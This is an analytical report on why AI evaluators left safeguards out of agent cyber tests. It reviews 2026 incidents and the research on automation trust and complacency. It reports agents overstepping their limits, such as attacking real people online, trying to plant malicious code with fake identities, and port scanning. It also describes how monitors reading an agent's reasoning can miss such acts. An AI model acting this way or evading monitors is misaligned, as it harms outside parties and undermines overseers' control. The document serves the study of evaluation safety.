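# Overtrust in alignment training as a hidden assumption in the design of AI evaluations

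## The assumption and the terms needed to examine it

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, explained why two models had gone beyond the limits of one of its cyber tests. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), one cause was that the testers had not specifically told the models not to exploit their open internet access or use social engineering (tricking people into helping with an attack). The institute wrote that it had not previously been clear that testers needed to give such instructions "when using models with alignment training".

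The test was a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times. In 10 runs, models took unauthorised actions on the live internet, some against real people. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to vouch for it.

Alignment training is meant to give a model values and habits that keep its behaviour acceptable without outside enforcement. The institute's sentence connects a belief about such training with a safeguard that the testers left out. The institute did not report that anyone had consciously decided to rely on the models' values, and people also use words like "not clear that it was necessary" for things they never considered. The institute's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, so the belief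 is at most one cause among several. To judge how much the belief explains, one needs to know what such a test consists of and what else could have stopped the models.

### What an agent evaluation consists of

An agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps by itself to complete a task. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools.

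The usual task in cyber testing is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the testers hide a piece of data on a practice system and the agent must break in and retrieve it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that the challenge is open-ended, meaning the testers prescribe no method. A larger version uses a simulated network, called a cyber range.

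Besides the model, such a test has a task prompt, which states the agent's goal and sometimes what is off limits, and tools, such as a command line. Evaluators normally provide an isolated machine, or sandbox, for the commands to run in. In Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software, the model runs outside the sandbox, and Inspect sends the commands the model requests into it. The evaluator has to add this isolation. *Sandboxing*, part of the Inspect documentation, explains that tool calls run in the main process of the evaluation unless the tool passes its work to a sandbox.

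A sandbox's network access is the set of other machines, if any, that it can reach. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the model has, how well the sandbox protects its host computer, and what the network lets through. A test can be strict on one axis and unrestricted on another. In July 2026, for example, virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but the route to the public internet was open.

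Monitoring covers anything that reads the agent's commands, written reasoning or network traffic, during or after the run. A stopping rule is the condition under which a person or program ends the run. It depends on a working off switch, which is why the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures.

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of that summer's incidents, treats the evaluation environment as part of the threat model, meaning the list of things that could go wrong and need a defence. The agent can damage whatever it can reach through the environment.

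### Why testers switch safeguards off

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while an alignment evaluation measures what it tends to do when it could misbehave. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to engage with the research tasks.

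A refusal is a result in a test like that, but it interferes with a capability evaluation. If a filter blocks the agent at the third step of an attack, the agent gets the same score as if it had been unable to take that step. The error matters because developers use these scores to decide how strong their safeguards must be. So testers ask the developer to turn off its provider safeguards, the filters and monitors it runs around a released model. AISI can do this as a trusted testing partner, and Anthropic has described running without cyber safeguards as standard for cybersecurity evaluations.

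Models being evaluated usually keep their alignment training. Provider safeguards are separate software, which a developer can switch off for one customer. Training changes the model itself, so a developer who wants a model without alignment training has to prepare another version, known as "helpful-only". Anthropic sometimes tests with such versions, but the models in its own 2026 incidents had their normal safety training.

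The typical capability test therefore runs with one of the developer's two protections removed and the other still in place. Anthropic described this practice as "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Alignment training can make containment look less urgent than it is, because the model being tested still seems protected.

### The layers that can stop a harmful act

With provider safeguards off, five layers remain.

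| Layer | How it stops a harmful act | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in values | The model declines, or breaks off midway | Values that hold up in this task, and a model that understands its situation |
| Scope instruction | The prompt states which targets and actions are permitted or forbidden, and the model complies | A rule that covers the case, and a model that follows it |
| Containment | The attempt fails because the agent has no route or no permission | Correct configuration, and no flaw that the agent can exploit |
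| Live monitoring | A program or person sees the act under way and blocks it | Detection in time, and the power to stop the run |
| Human review | A person reads the record or the product before the harm spreads | Time, attention and enough knowledge to recognise the problem |

Trained-in values and scope instructions both work through the model's own choices, while containment should work whatever the model chooses. UK AISI concluded from its incident that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". The Australian guidance similarly warns against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model.

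Scope instructions can easily leave out a rule that the model needs. After its own incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access") (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). If someone has misconfigured the network, the claim leaves the model with a false belief and no rule against using the internet. A prompt can also specify targets but not methods. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that AISI's prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet.

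An agent can do wrong without breaking a written rule. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's policies or controls, "explicit or implicit". Someone or something still has to enforce an implicit limit, and if the prompt omits it and the network allows the act, the model has to infer the limit.

The layers can also fail together. Many monitors read the model's written reasoning, so if the model convinces itself that its victims are simulated, a monitor that follows the reasoning may believe it too. AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), warns of this and cites Anthropic's finding that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's own incident. The study calls alignment only one measure, alongside hardened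 environments and monitoring. Before resuming most of its evaluations, AISI strengthened the layers outside the model by tightening internet controls, introducing real-time monitoring and revising how it designs its tests (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### How the load moves: an invented example

A tester builds an exercise with two machines. The agent works on one and has to find a password file on the other. A firewall blocks every other address, so the tester sees no reason to include a rule about outside systems in the prompt. A colleague reads the logs every Friday. Later, the agent keeps failing because it lacks a common piece of software, so the tester opens the firewall to let the agent download it. The tester doesn't change the prompt, and the colleague still reads the logs only on Fridays.

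Until March, the firewall kept the agent away from strangers' computers. Now only the agent's trained-in values do, since the Friday reader can report an attack only after it has happened. Nobody chose this arrangement or documented it. The scores don't reflect it either, because for fifty runs the agent finds the file on the second machine and has no reason to look elsewhere.

In the fifty-first run, the second machine crashes at start-up. The agent still has its order to find a password file, and it can reach the whole internet. The tester learns only now how far the agent's values can be relied on, since the fifty clean runs were poor evidence of that. The tester could have avoided the problem with little effort in March by opening the firewall to only a single download site, or at least by adding a line to the prompt.

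### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Trust is the belief that a system will do what one needs in an uncertain situation. Reliance is acting as if that belief were true, for example by leaving out a check. A tester can trust a model's values and still keep the firewall closed, because doing so takes little effort. Another tester may doubt the model but run the test without a firewall because the deadline is close and nobody is free to configure the network. An outsider could not tell this from trust, so a missing safeguard is only weak evidence of what its designer believed.

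Calibration is the match between trust in a system and how reliable it is under the conditions at hand. Overtrust is trust that exceeds that reliability, so even modest trust can be overtrust if conditions have changed. In simulated reruns of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often continued an attack that it called harmful when asked about it separately. Anyone who had based their trust on those answers would have overtrusted the model's conduct.

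Calibration can also become outdated. UK AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models. It admitted that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Checking rarely is not complacent if failures are rare and do little harm. Automation bias means relying on a system's output, or its lack of output, instead of looking for evidence oneself. In the invented exercise, the colleague who skips a few Fridays because the logs are always dull is complacent. The colleague would show automation bias by reading the agent's remark in the log that a certain address belongs to the exercise and not looking the address up, or by taking the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing happened. Overtrust may cause both lapses,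 though tiredness or overwork can cause them too.

Researchers developed these last two ideas mainly by studying people who watch a machine while it runs, such as pilots. A tester who leaves a rule out of a prompt does so before there is anything to watch. It is an open question how far findings about operators apply to designers, and much of the case for calling the institute's omission "overtrust" depends on the answer.

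### Three assumptions behind a missing safeguard

People who leave a prohibition out of an evaluation may be assuming that the model will behave, that the sandbox is sealed, or that someone would notice misbehavior. The 2026 incidents include examples of each assumption.

The belief that the model will behave is about values, because it concerns what an agent will do with a route that the testers know it has. This is the belief in AISI's sentence, and the institute knew that its agent had such a route. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the institute's technical report as stating that internet access was a deliberate part of the configuration and that no sandbox escape took place. The absence of network restrictions surprised Willison more than the attacks that followed.

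The belief that a sandbox is sealed is a belief about engineering. Testers who hold it hardly need to trust the model, since even a malicious agent cannot harm strangers from inside a sealed sandbox. In the runs that Anthropic reviewed, the prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access without Anthropic or the partner company that provided the environment knowing. Anthropic later wrote that it had been relying largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. That was overtrust in containment and should not be counted as evidence of overtrust in alignment training.

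The belief that someone would notice assumes that monitors and the people behind them would both detect a problem and stop it. AISI's general security monitoring caught its incident only afterwards, because the institute had not built real-time monitoring for that evaluation. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recounts that monitoring at OpenAI, the company behind GPT-5.6 Sol, detected port scanning, a search for ways into other machines, on 27 June 2026, but that the evaluation continued.

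One way to tell the assumptions apart is to ask what the testers would have needed to learn to add the missing rule. Anthropic's testers would have added it if they had learned that a network route was open. AISI's testers had opened the route themselves, so they would have needed to learn that a model with alignment training might use it to attack strangers.

Testers may half-hold all three beliefs, and the combination can feel safer than it is. Suppose the model's values, the sandbox and the monitoring each fail in one out of ten runs of a difficult exercise. All three would fail together in one run in a thousand if the failures were independent, and in one run in ten if they always coincided. A hard task that pushes an agent to probe its sandbox, and to justify the probing in terms its monitor accepts, makes the failures more likely to coincide and so moves the true rate closer to one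 in ten.

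## Theories of trust, reliance and complacency

The beliefs that lead people to omit a safeguard can build up without anyone deciding to adopt them. Psychologists and engineers studied how this happens long before AI agents existed, mostly in industrial plants and cockpits, where a person monitors a machine as it works. Only some of their theories apply well to evaluators.

### What automation leaves for people to do

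Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at plants where a computer ran the process and a person stood by for emergencies. Mistakes by the engineers who automate a plant can be a major source of trouble once it is running, though the engineers may regard the operator as the unreliable part. They also automate only what they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of other tasks.

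The operator's remaining work is mostly monitoring, plus taking over in a crisis. Taking over requires more skill than usual, but the operator has had little recent practice. Monitoring may be the worse problem, although it looks easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened on it. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

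An industrial plant uses a computer because the computer decides faster, and on more information, than a person can. The operator therefore can't check each decision and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Someone reading a hacking agent's transcript is in much the same position. They can see that the agent scanned an address, but may not know whose it was.

Automatic control can also hide a fault. A controller that compensates for a leak keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Agents often work around faults instead. In the invented exercise with two machines, the second machine crashed and the agent was free to look for a password file elsewhere. A simpler program would have stopped with an error message, and the tester would have repaired the machine.

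*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed how well engineers had dealt with these problems and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. It added one from cloud computing, where cheap computing resources can make systems less dependable when developers bypass company procedures. In that case the weak point is the people who build the system, whose situation is closer to an evaluator's.

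### Misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) gave the field its standard vocabulary. "Use" is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms.

False alarms are hard to avoid when a monitor is looking for a rare event. Suppose an agent breaks its limits in one run out of 1,000, and a monitor catches 90% of these runs but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 runs, the monitor raises 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. Staff who investigate the first fifty alarms will probably find at most one or two real violations. They may well stop investigating, and the monitor would then give them almost no protection.

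The fourth term, "abuse", refers to designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people involved, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation. This category fits evaluators best, although the word sounds harsher than its definition. A tester who depends on the model to work out which machines are off limits has automated a safety function. The job of the person reading the logs also becomes a by-product if the tester hasn't asked what that person can still catch.

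### What trust rests on

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on trust between people and trust in machines to explain the behaviour these terms describe. It treats trust as an attitude based on beliefs about a system. People who trust a system are more likely to intend to rely on it, but a lack of time can stop them from doing so, and people with low confidence in doing the job by hand can rely on a system without trusting it much. Trust has the most influence when a system is too complex to understand fully and no procedure covers the situation, as is generally true when testing a new agent.

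Lee and See divide the information behind trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. For an agent, performance means its behaviour in earlier runs. Process would mean knowing what produces its choices, which testers seldom do in any detail. Alignment training mainly supplies information about purpose, because a tester who hears that a developer trained a model to avoid harm learns what the developer wanted.

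Trust in a machine can begin with its purpose and come to rest on its performance later, the reverse of the order often seen between people. Lee and See describe a study in which operators read a description of what the automation was for and started out with high trust in its purpose. Testers of a newly released model are often in this position, with a short record to go on and a clear statement of good intentions.

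People also trust whole categories. They trust engineers they have never met because they know that engineers are educated and regulated. "Models with alignment training", the phrase in AISI's explanation, is such a category, and it includes models with very different abilities. Lee and See warn that trust based on a category is fragile in abnormal situations, because the assurances behind it may hold only in normal ones. A cyber test that asks a model to carry out attacks with the developer's filters switched off is an abnormal situation.

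### How well trust fits the system

Besides calibration, Lee and See use two other measures of fit.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an agent breaks its limits once in 10,000 runs on one kind of task and once in 100 on another. If a tester is only slightly more careful with the second task, their trust has poor resolution.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time. Someone whose trust has high functional specificity might trust a model to refuse a stranger's request for malware but doubt that it will stop itself halfway through an attack it has been told to carry out. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as the system or its surroundings change. AISI's outdated judgement about open internet access lacked temporal specificity.

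These measures matter because a tester can judge a model correctly on average but still badly misjudge it on a task that could hurt someone.

Trust also takes time to adjust. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes the adjustment fairly well. The simplest equation of this kind is

dT/dt = (P − T)/τ

where T is trust, P is the performance that the operator observes, measured on the same scale, and τ is a time constant. After a fault, P drops and trust moves towards it, quickly at first and then more slowly. The larger τ is, the longer trust lags behind. In work by Lee and Moray (1994), a time-series model built on this idea accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance.

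P is the weak point because it covers only what the operator observes. People may check a highly trusted system less often, and Lee and See note that trust may then keep growing even if the system has occasional faults.

Some behavior can be observed only by taking a risk. Lee and See point out that operators cannot watch automation carry out an action unless they rely on it to do so. Similarly, a tester who keeps the firewall closed cannot observe whether the agent would leave a stranger's server alone, and opening the firewall to find out puts the server at risk. A simulated internet avoids this dilemma, as long as the agent behaves there as it would on the real one.

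### Complacency and bias as problems of attention

Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias separately, the first in people who monitor automated processes and the second in people who take advice from decision aids. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) argues that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

In their model, a person's attitudes and the system's apparent reliability create a potential for complacency. Whether it affects behaviour depends largely on the situation. If other tasks also need attention, the person shifts attention to them from the automated task, which seems to be running well. The person then checks less of the raw information that could reveal an error, or looks at it without taking it in. As long as the system works, this does no harm, and the absence of harm strengthens the habit. When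 the system fails, the person may miss a problem that triggered no alert (an error of omission) or follow wrong advice (an error of commission).

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect both experts and novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. If they are right, reminding log reviewers to stay alert will achieve little. Giving them fewer logs or fewer other duties is more promising.

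### How much checking is enough?

Calling people complacent implies that they should have checked more. Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that nobody can establish this without first working out the optimal rate of checking. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they wrote that calling operators complacent blames them for missing signals when the fault may lie in poor system design.

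A missed failure doesn't prove that the operator was complacent. Someone with six instruments to read must divide their time between them, and even the best possible schedule will miss some failures because nobody is looking at the right instrument at the time. Lee and See cite Moray's term for such a schedule, "eutactic", meaning that it balances the time and effort that monitoring takes against the probability of failure.

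*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. It assigned costs to different ways of dividing attention and calculated the best one, which was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from earlier experiments, participants with constantly reliable automation had a more "expensive" pattern of monitoring according to the model. This supports the charge of complacency only if one accepts the model's costs.

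Anyone who uses the word about an evaluator must similarly estimate how often the agent breaks its limits, how much harm results, what resources a check takes, and what the staff would otherwise do with the time. They must then show that the evaluator checked less than these estimates justified, using only figures the evaluator could have had beforehand. AISI, for example, could not have used the failure rate from its July test to design that test.

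This standard is demanding for live monitoring, where every hour of attention is taken from other work, but it is much easier to apply to a line in a prompt. When a safeguard takes a minute to add and leaving it out could harm outsiders, almost any plausible failure rate justifies including it.

In a 2012 paper summarised by Aerossurance, safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones proposed dropping the word "complacency" and talking about how people perceive and tolerate risk. Either they did not see the danger, or they saw it and thought it acceptable. This distinction fits the 2026 incidents well. Anthropic did not perceive the risk because it was unaware of its models' network route, while AISI had considered the risk of open internet access and tolerated it.

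### How a team loses a safeguard

Taken together, these theories suggest how a team could lose a safeguard even though each step seemed reasonable at the time.

Complacency begins with a clean record. Aerossurance recounts a near miss on a railway close to Doncaster, England, in May 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their site without having the line blocked to trains, and nothing had happened, so they assumed it would be fine to do the same after lunch. A record without incidents makes a safeguard look redundant in the same way, even when the safeguard prevented the incidents. After fifty runs behind a closed firewall, a tester knows nothing about what the agent would do with an open one unless somebody has read the list of blocked connections.

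Meanwhile, the safeguard's drawbacks are easy to see. A closed network makes the exercise less realistic and stops the agent from downloading ordinary tools. Live monitoring takes up staff time, and a long list of prohibitions may make the agent so cautious that its score drops. The team accepts these drawbacks in every run, but it can't see the accidents that the safeguard prevents.

So someone drops the safeguard, perhaps without deciding to. A tester might open the network for one run and forget to close it, or copy the configuration of an old exercise to set up a new one.

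Opening the firewall makes failures harder to see, because each forbidden connection, previously recorded as a blocked attempt, now looks like ordinary traffic. Suppose an agent breaks its limits in 8% of runs. A team that detects every violation has only about a 1.5% chance of seeing fifty clean runs in a row. If the team detects one violation in ten, the chance is about 67%, so it would probably see no violations even though the agent had committed about four.

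Finally, the system may change while its record still shows no failures. A new model replaces the old one, or the tasks get harder and the runs longer. The team's trust then rests on evidence about a different system, and this may continue until a failure is too large to overlook. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found this kind of drift when it analysed 71 incidents from 2015 in which trains could have struck track workers. In more than half, conditions on site had changed from those assumed in the safety plan.

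This sequence is a hypothesis about any particular incident. It implies that people had a safeguard, or at least considered one, and gave it up after a quiet period. It doesn't fit a team that never thought of the safeguard, or one that knew the risk and skipped the safeguard to meet a deadline. AISI's explanation matches the last step, the outdated judgement, better than the earlier ones. To apply the whole sequence to AISI, one would need to know whether its previous tests had tighter limits and, if so, why those limits were removed.

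### When an organisation gets used to warnings

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. The shuttle's designers assumed that hot gas would not damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated, concluded that the seals had enough safety margin, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When it appeared again on later flights, they treated the earlier decision as a precedent and each safe return as further evidence that the risk was acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

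Vaughan found that the engineers and managers were mostly following the rules. They held reviews and filled in the required paperwork, and the deviance was obvious only to outsiders or in hindsight. This adds to theories of individual trust because, once an organisation has recorded a risk as acceptable, new staff inherit that judgement with the files and don't need to trust the seals themselves.

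Normalization of deviance also differs from the silent loss of a safeguard. The shuttle engineers had warnings and explained them away, whereas a team without monitoring may never get a warning. Evidence of normalization of deviance at an AI evaluator would be earlier out-of-bounds behaviour that staff noticed and came to treat as routine. The OpenAI evaluation that continued after monitoring detected port scanning could be one step in that process, but one case isn't enough to establish a pattern.

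### Evaluators are designers

The half-hour limit on vigilance, the loss of manual skill and the competition between tasks apply directly to people who monitor agents or read their logs. They do much less to explain why a designer who has days to think leaves something out. Bainbridge remarked that people who work without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, so a designer's omission needs another explanation.

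The ideas about trust apply better to designers. A designer's trust, like an operator's, can be too high, too coarse or out of date. Designers often have to decide before the new model has done anything, so they may have little to base their trust on except the model's stated purpose or its category. The feedback loop also applies, although it runs more slowly, from one evaluation to the next. It may be even more dangerous for designers, because an operator who neglects the instruments for a few minutes can still go back to them, while any monitoring or rule that a designer leaves out is missing from every run.

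Still, this is extrapolation, because the studies that Lee and See review are largely about people who operate automation or take its advice, not people deciding whether to install a safeguard. The studies support the claim that designers could overtrust alignment training in this way, but showing that a particular designer did so requires evidence about that designer.

### Agents look for a way through

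Machines in this literature mostly fail passively, through faults rather than by pursuing a harmful outcome. Lee and See mention one such case, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

An agent with a hard task looks for ways to complete it, which can include exploiting flaws in its environment. If a random action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular flaw, an agent that makes 500 independent attempts will find it about 39% of the time. An agent that reasons about where flaws are likely to be should do better. The failure rate therefore depends on how capable the agent is, how hard the task is and what exploitable flaws the environment has. A record from an older model or an easier task can quickly become worthless, so temporal specificity is more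 important for agents than for autopilots.

The idea of trust based on purpose changes more. Lee and See wrote that automation lacks intentions and embodies those of its designers, so loyalty and shared values, which are central to trust between people, are hard to apply to machines. Alignment training is an attempt to give a machine values, so trusting a model to leave strangers alone is in some ways more like trusting a colleague than trusting a pump. But the intention to give a model values doesn't show that the training succeeded. While an engineer can check that a valve closes, a developer who trains a model to respect limits has to test how far the training worked and in which situations.

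The optimal rate of checking also becomes harder to define. The usual calculation assumes that the failure rate does not depend on whether anyone is checking. If an agent can tell when it is being watched and behaves differently, the failure rate does depend on checking, and the problem is more like auditing taxes than monitoring instruments.

Bainbridge's advice about fast failures applies directly to AI evaluations. If a process can fail within seconds, a person cannot step in soon enough, so the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. An agent can likewise attack a stranger's server before a reviewer has opened the log, so an evaluator who can't block the attack automatically should not run the test if the harm would be unacceptable.

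## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automation

If complacency is a matter of attention, people should miss more of a machine's failures when it has been working well and they have other things to do. Laboratories are good for testing this because experimenters decide when the machine fails, so they know every failure a participant misses. Several classic experiments used simple flight simulators, often flown by students.

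### Steady reliability and missed failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence. Forty people flew a computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. They kept an aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to detect themselves. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed either high or low throughout for some participants, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

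After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When the gauges were the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or varied. People missed failures when they had something else to look at, not because the gauges were too hard to read.

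In *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the experiment with 24 participants and an eye tracker. Sixteen gauge readings went wrong in every ten-minute block. The automation corrected 14 of them in its highly reliable mode and nine in its less reliable mode, and left the rest to the participant. Participants had ten seconds to react to a failure before the gauge reset itself, and nobody told them when they had missed one.

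Participants whose automation was always highly reliable detected the fewest failures. They also had the fewest to find, and people tend to overlook rare signals, so rarity alone might explain the result. To check, Bagheri and Jamieson compared them with the alternating groups during those groups' highly reliable blocks, when everyone had two failures to find. The alternating groups still did better. Earlier experience evidently mattered, probably because the automation's recent poor performance gave people a reason to keep looking.

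The two studies disagree about automation with constantly low reliability. In 1993, people using it detected about as few failures as people using automation with constantly high reliability, but in the replication they did about as well as the alternating groups. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that their procedure differed from the original, since some of its details were not readily available. The 1993 result suggests that constant reliability, whether high or low, makes people worse at monitoring, while the replication suggests that only constantly high reliability does.

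The eye tracker showed that participants whose automation had constantly high reliability left longer gaps between looks at the gauges than the other participants did. Longer gaps make faults easier to miss. If a fault is visible for ten seconds, someone who looks at the gauges every ten seconds will always see it, someone who looks every 20 seconds will see it half the time, and someone who looks every 40 seconds will see it a quarter of the time. In the experiment, longer gaps went with fewer detections, with a correlation of −0.57.

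Other results fit the idea of complacency less well. The gaps grew over the first three blocks but shrank from the fourth onwards, although complacency should deepen as a clean record gets longer. Participants with constantly good automation also had the least confidence in their ability to catch failures, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They may have suspected that they were missing some failures.

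The groups also didn't differ in how much they said they trusted the automation. This isn't strong evidence that their trust was equal, because with six people per group the test had only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference. Across individuals, those who reported more trust tended to detect fewer failures, with a correlation of −0.39. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that detection scores alone cannot establish complacency, and that researchers would also have to compare people's monitoring with an optimal rate, as Moray had argued.

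### Silence and bad advice

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, described an experiment in which automation could mislead people with a recommendation, which automation that only corrects gauges can't do. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said that the other instruments were always right.

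The flights contained 100 events. In six, the aid failed to announce something that needed a response, so participants could make an error of omission. In another six, it recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, and participants who followed the recommendation made an error of commission.

| Type of event | Number | Average correct without the aid | Average correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
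| Aid gave correct advice | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Aid gave wrong advice | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The students without the aid received no advice, so the labels in the first column describe what the aid did for the other group. Their score of 6.0 on the wrong-advice events is their total score minus their other scores.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed wrong advice about two-thirds of the time, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed the wrong advice all six times.

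Even so, the aid improved their total score. With it, they gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve events where it failed. People would be better off without the aid if a mistake on one of those twelve events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event.

Using the aid looks better as its failures become rarer. If the aid failed on 12 events in 1,000 and people otherwise behaved in the same way, the break-even ratio would rise to about 20. A designer who looked only at average performance would then judge the aid to be very good. But some failures are far more than 20 times as bad as an ordinary mistake. When people monitor a hacking agent, an ordinary mistake might be an inaccurate score, while a failure might be an attack on a stranger's server.

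*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) appears to report the same experiment. According to the abstract, participants without automation outperformed those with it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but in the NASA report the group with the aid performed better overall.

These students relied too much on the aid even though they underestimated it. The aid announced 94% of events, but on average they thought it announced about 81%, and they also underestimated how often its advice was correct. Someone who saw only the events they missed would have wrongly guessed that they overtrusted the aid.

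How students thought about their job was a better predictor. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. However, the students filled in this questionnaire after their flights, so some may have been explaining behaviour that had another cause.

### A second person, instructions and accountability

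A common response to human error is to have a second person share the task. Skitka tested this approach with 144 students, who flew four simulated flights either alone or in pairs. In each pair, one student flew the aircraft and made all the responses. The other helped monitor the instruments and worked on multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

The second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or about 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss an event only about 10% of the time. Pairs did much worse than that, probably because both people were busy and relied on the same aid. They may also have left the work to each other. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many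 errors in groups of three as they did alone.

The same experiment compared three kinds of instruction. The first group learned that they could verify the aid's advice, and the second group learned that they had to. The third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every piece of advice.

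The on-screen reminder had no effect, and the order to verify did not significantly reduce errors either. The group that learned about the errors followed wrong advice 2.59 times out of six, compared with 3.84 for the first group, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, but missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results are compatible with that conclusion, since even the best-instructed group followed wrong advice more than 40% of the time.

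The experiment doesn't settle why instruction would help with bad advice but not with silence. One possible reason is that advice comes at a definite moment, which gives a person who knows the danger a cue to check. To catch an event that the aid has missed, people have to keep looking at the instruments without a cue throughout the flight, which takes attention from their other tasks.

Students flying for course credit have little reason to care how well they do, so experimenters also studied professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots on airline-style automation. These pilots normally flew "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The scenarios allowed both kinds of error, and the experimenters made some of the pilots accountable for their performance.

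Imposing accountability had no significant effect. But Mosier and colleagues found afterwards that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Pilots who are already careful may feel more accountable, so this correlation doesn't show that an employer could reduce errors by making staff feel accountable.

The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. This is a problem when investigating an incident by asking people what they checked. For example, a reviewer could sincerely recall seeing a normal network log that nobody had opened.

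### Learning from failures

Warning people that automation can fail is easy, and experimenters often do it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experiencing failures works better. They asked 24 engineering students to run the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and other readings, and they had two smaller tasks to do at the same time.

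During training, the experimenters told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten training faults, and the experimenters gave feedback to make sure these students knew about the misses. The other half trained with an aid that made no mistakes.

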